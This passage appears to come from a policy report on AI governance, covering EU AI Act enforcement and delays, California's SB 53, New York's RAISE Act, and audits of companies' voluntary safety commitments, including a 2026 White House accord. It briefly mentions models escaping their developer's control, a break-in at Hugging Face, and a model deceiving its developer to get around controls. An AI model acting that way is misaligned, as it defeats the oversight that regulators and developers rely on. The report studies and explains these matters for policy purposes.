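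Soares reports that the AI Office has only 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few most capable developers and expects its first three to six months to set the tone for years.

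Enforcement could also provoke trade retaliation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission hesitates to act against OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it feared tariffs or doubted its legal case.

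### The Digital Omnibus

The stricter duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or control medical devices, were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in its Digital Omnibus package. The final amendment, in force since July 2026, delayed the duties for most uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

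The Commission's practical reasons were that the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards companies would follow to comply, and that many countries had not chosen the authorities to supervise those companies. It also wanted to cut costs and make European companies more competitive, and estimated that the wider digital package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

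In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the duties for high-risk AI and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman answered, "There is no stop the clock," but four months later the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, calculated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, a third more than two years earlier. These figures do not establish how much the lobbying changed the rules.

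The case for waiting was stronger than its critics acknowledged. Standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied with the rules without them, but they would not have known whether they had done enough. Some products also need a certificate from an approved body before they can be sold, and a manufacturer cannot get one if its country has not approved any. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to manage this uncertainty than small ones.

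Missing standards only partly explain the delay, because the Act already allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards were late. The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of standards, but Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the delay will continue even if the standards are finished early. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, more than half the members of the main standards committee came from companies and consultancies, so industry had influence over the standards whose absence justified the delay. There is no good evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose.

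Lobbyists did not get everything they wanted. The companies had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on time in August 2025. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems built on a developer's own model. Legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026. These apps create sexual images of people without their consent, which is a clear externality. The ban cost European industry little, since few respectable companies want to sell such images.

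Economic aims therefore seem to have delayed a large set of safeguards that would have been costly to many firms. This is fairly good evidence that commercial pressure can postpone legal protection. It is weaker evidence that such pressure crowds out safety at frontier developers, a handful of mostly American firms whose duties for their models did not change.

### When a company's own policy becomes law

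In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which leaves out both requirements.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows the state to fine them for breaking it. A promise that a company could once abandon at will is now legally binding while it stays in the framework. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, after the law took effect.

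This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since they risk fines only for breaking precise ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Under rules that make such policies binding, that kind of ambiguity could become a legal defence.

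New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeated breaches. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. In November, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

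| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models presumed or found to pose systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
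| Core duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| First report of a serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

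Alder's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold but below California's. If its next model took 2 × 10^26, Alder would also have to publish a framework in California and report on the model before releasing it. But the fine for breaking the framework would be at most $1 million per violation, which a company of Alder's size earns in about half an hour. Bad publicity and the law's protection for whistleblowers probably give such a company more reason to comply than the fine.

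California's reporting duty is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may not qualify. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

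California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is the most serious action by a state so far, and the court has not yet ruled.

### Attempts in Washington to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. Overturning a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it.

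The administration argues that companies cannot innovate if they have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Differing rules do burden companies, especially small ones, but this is a weak objection to these two laws because New York largely copied California's text and both laws exempt developers with less revenue from the main duties. A federal law at least as strict could replace both without making anyone less safe. Blocking the state laws without passing such a law would remove the duties.

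### Do such rules slow innovation?

The best evidence that binding rules can reduce innovation comes from older regulation. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Some of the missing apps presumably depended on collecting data that the law was meant to protect, but the economists estimate that consumers also lost useful ones.

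Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) examined French labour rules that apply once a firm has 50 employees. Firms just below that size were less likely to innovate when demand grew, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimate that the rules reduced economy-wide innovation by about 5 percent, mostly by discouraging small improvements rather than radical inventions.

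A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4 percent of its value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, claimed in the same year that a small firm with one such system could pay up to €400,000. Most of the difference is the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission's researchers said many firms would already have. Both estimates are forecasts for high-risk uses, and neither covers frontier models.

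For frontier developers, paperwork is a minor expense. If Alder employed 50 people on compliance at €200,000 each, it would spend €10 million a year, or 0.05 percent of its turnover. Delaying a release could cost much more. If Alder spent 20 working days on tests instead of five, it would release its model three weeks later. If the model brought in €5 billion a year, the delay would reduce revenue by nearly €300 million by the end of that year. Some customers would buy later instead, but others might go to a rival.

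How many customers Alder loses depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. If they must all test for as long before selling in Europe, Alder doesn't fall behind them there, and the rule removes much of the reason to hurry. The studies of apps and French firms measure how rules affect the amount of innovation, but not whether rules stop rivals from cutting corners to keep up with each other, or how much harm the rules prevent.

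Developers can avoid some of the cost by releasing their models in Europe last. In 2024 Meta released a new model that could process images but withheld it from the EU, complaining that EU regulators were unpredictable. European customers had to wait or do without it. The delay did not protect people outside Europe, although a model that escapes its developer's control could harm them as easily as anyone in the EU.

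## Whether companies keep promises made to governments

In July 2023, before any of these laws applied, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights, label AI-generated images and audio, and report what their models could and could not do. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited the 16 companies' compliance using what they had published by the end of 2024.

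### Turning a promise into a score

Wang and colleagues turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They collected each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for more documents. Two of them independently scored each company on every question, giving 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what it promised and 0 if not. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording caused much of the disagreement.

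"Protecting children" is one of the vaguest promises. It could mean blocking abusive images, limiting how young children use chatbots, or many other things. The researchers gave the point for any constructive step, and eleven companies got it. Adobe earned it by scanning for known images of child sexual abuse, and Meta by working with two child-protection organisations. The researchers did not mark Meta down for using encryption that prevents the detection of child exploitation on its platforms. A stricter auditor could have refused the point to Meta, and perhaps to others, for the same conduct.

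The companies also promised to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Seven companies got this point. Adobe had extended its programme to its image generator, so it scored 1. Salesforce cited its programme as a success but did not say that it covered AI systems, so it scored 0. Two auditors would probably give the same scores. If Salesforce's programme does cover AI systems, the company could earn the point by saying so on its website.

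The auditor also has to decide how to score promises that a company's documents don't mention. Suppose the documents show that a company kept 15 of 30 promises and broke 3, and contain nothing about the other 12. The company scores 50 percent if those 12 count as failures, but 83 percent (15 out of 18) if the auditor leaves them out. Counting them as failures is unfair to a company that does the work privately, but leaving them out would reward companies for publishing less. Wang and colleagues counted them as failures. They also ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

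### What the 2023 signatories had done

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 4 points (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or trace images and sound made by AI | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and tests | 64% |
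| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Probe models for dangers, using staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest average is inflated because half the companies got full marks despite making no models that produce images or sound. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. Anthropic received four points for having no such models. Without those four questions, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 percent.

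The lowest average, for protecting model weights, is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results. The difference matches the effect of changing one company's score, and Palantir gets no points in one list and full marks in another. With only 16 companies, one judgement can move an average by six percentage points. A low score also doesn't show that weights were easy to steal, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

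All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, so this is consistent with companies mainly keeping the promises that suit them commercially. However, some of the 16 largely built on other companies' models and had less to evaluate.

Another question was whether the company advances AI safety research. OpenAI got the point, although in 2024 it had dissolved the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Any real contribution earned the point, so the score could not show whether OpenAI was doing more or less safety research than before. An audit built from such questions could give a company the same score every year while commercial pressure reduced its safety work.

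### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February, around the time of the summit. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft that month, missed its own May deadline for the final version and finished it in August.

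Eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other five were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

The 12 published frameworks differ a good deal in substance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them for SaferAI against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best mark any company achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent, so the companies could triple the median by copying one another.

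Several things were missing from most of the frameworks:

- Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for dangers nobody had predicted. They concentrated on known categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- No company scored as much as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. They used words such as "severe" where an aviation regulator might expect a maximum number of accidents per million flights.
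- For loss of control over a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.
- Seven of the 12 gave no role to internal audit, and few described a senior executive responsible for risk.

Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they kept their promises to the White House, while SaferAI scored how demanding the promises in their frameworks were. Anthropic got 80 percent from Wang and colleagues and 34 percent from SaferAI, and Cohere got 43 and 8 percent. SaferAI set a high standard for an industry that is only a few years old, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down.

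Checking whether a company follows its own framework usually requires a reviewer with access inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how such a review could work. The simplest method is to grade the framework's sentences as written, but this leaves much to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can first translate each sentence into a control, a specific step that a reviewer can check. For example, "We test our models regularly" might become "the biology team repeats its tests every three months and the head of safety signs the results", and a reviewer can then look for the signatures. But as with an ISO certificate, the company under review may decide how demanding the step is.

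In the strongest Seoul promise, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold. No public audit appears to have tested whether they have kept it. To check this, an outsider would need to know what a company found in its tests and what it decided afterwards, but companies choose how much of that to publish.

### Answers nobody had promised to give

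The G7's reporting framework is harder still to audit. Later in 2025 the OECD compared the first 20 sets of answers to its questionnaire, but the comparison can show only which practices the organisations describe. It also cannot produce a compliance rate, because the G7 code has no signatories. There is therefore no list of companies that should have answered, and a company that ignores the questionnaire has not broken a promise.

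The answers would be more useful if someone checked them against other evidence, as Wang and colleagues did for claims about the White House commitments. Meta, for instance, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers had already counted that as public reporting, and gave points for sharing information only if a company shared more than it told the public.

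### The White House Accord

Only six companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026, another set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

The one-page accord describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

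President Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the critic Gary Marcus noted that it contains nothing about pacing, which some signatories had supported two weeks earlier.

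Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects to the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has violated such wording. They use "will" for a commitment to meet regularly and discuss standards, which is one of the easiest things in the pact to do.

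Consumer-protection law may give the accord some force. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy official, explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, can treat a company's public commitment as deceptive if the company does not keep it.

Deception law works best for precise promises. If a company says it has hired an auditor and has not, the statement is false. If it says its controls are "robust" and a model then escapes, it can argue for years about what "robust" meant. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must obtain an order, and can then seek a fine if the company breaks it. The law is also about misleading customers, so it is harder to apply when the victim is an outsider such as Hugging Face.

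AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on a blog critical of the accord, reports that on 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their agents and what they disclose about incidents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors. He might therefore want to hold them to their promises, or he might doubt that the promises matter.

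### Dates for the accord's promises

The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody can score the companies yet, but an auditor could already work out what to look for:

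| Deadline | Commitment | What would count as evidence | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company identifies the team | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor confirms it | What the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | A published roadmap | Whether the controls work |
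| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether they are strict enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The company confirms the meeting | What the directors learned and did |

These promises improve on "believe" and "should", since an outsider could check by New Year whether a company has an auditor. The last promise is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a statement that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company whose committee never meets could still say that it had tried. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire one in December, release several models and receive the first report a year later.

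The companies will also choose the auditors, and under the accord the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. Congressman Ro Khanna wants the reports to go to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. That would help, because an auditor who reports only to the client has little power if the client ignores the findings. California passed the first law on audit standards in September, according to the same article. Common standards would make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor.

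### Whether the promise made the difference

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe a point for the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition Adobe had founded in 2019, four years before it promised the White House that it would work with its industry on labelling AI content. Their automated search went back to the beginning of 2023, so it could also find steps that companies took months before they signed.

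Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. The two-month gap can hardly explain the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If they are right, the first group's higher average partly reflects which companies were willing to sign early.

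The frameworks published just before the Paris summit are better evidence that a promise can change what companies do. Several companies published theirs at about the same time, shortly before a deadline they had accepted, and it is hard to think of another reason for the timing. But the deadline may have led them only to write down what they already did, and eight companies that had made the same promise missed the deadline.

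The accord will raise the same problem. AI Central argues that every signatory already had all four layers. If so, all six could pass an audit in February without having changed anything. But AI Central's claim is too strong, at least judging by the companies' written frameworks. SaferAI graded 12 companies, including all six signatories, and seven of the 12 frameworks gave no role to internal audit. Only six of the graded companies were non-signatories, so at least one signatory's framework must have lacked that role.

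Nautilus reports that in the week of the signing, OpenAI said it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. This decision would not count toward OpenAI's compliance with the accord, because none of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The report would be more convincing if each company also published, on the day it signed, how many people and how much computing power it already devoted to the work. An auditor could then measure the change. Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the meeting but made no promise, offer a rough comparison for the accord. If they too have outside auditors and board reviews by mid-2027, the accord probably wasn't the reason the six signatories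 adopted them.
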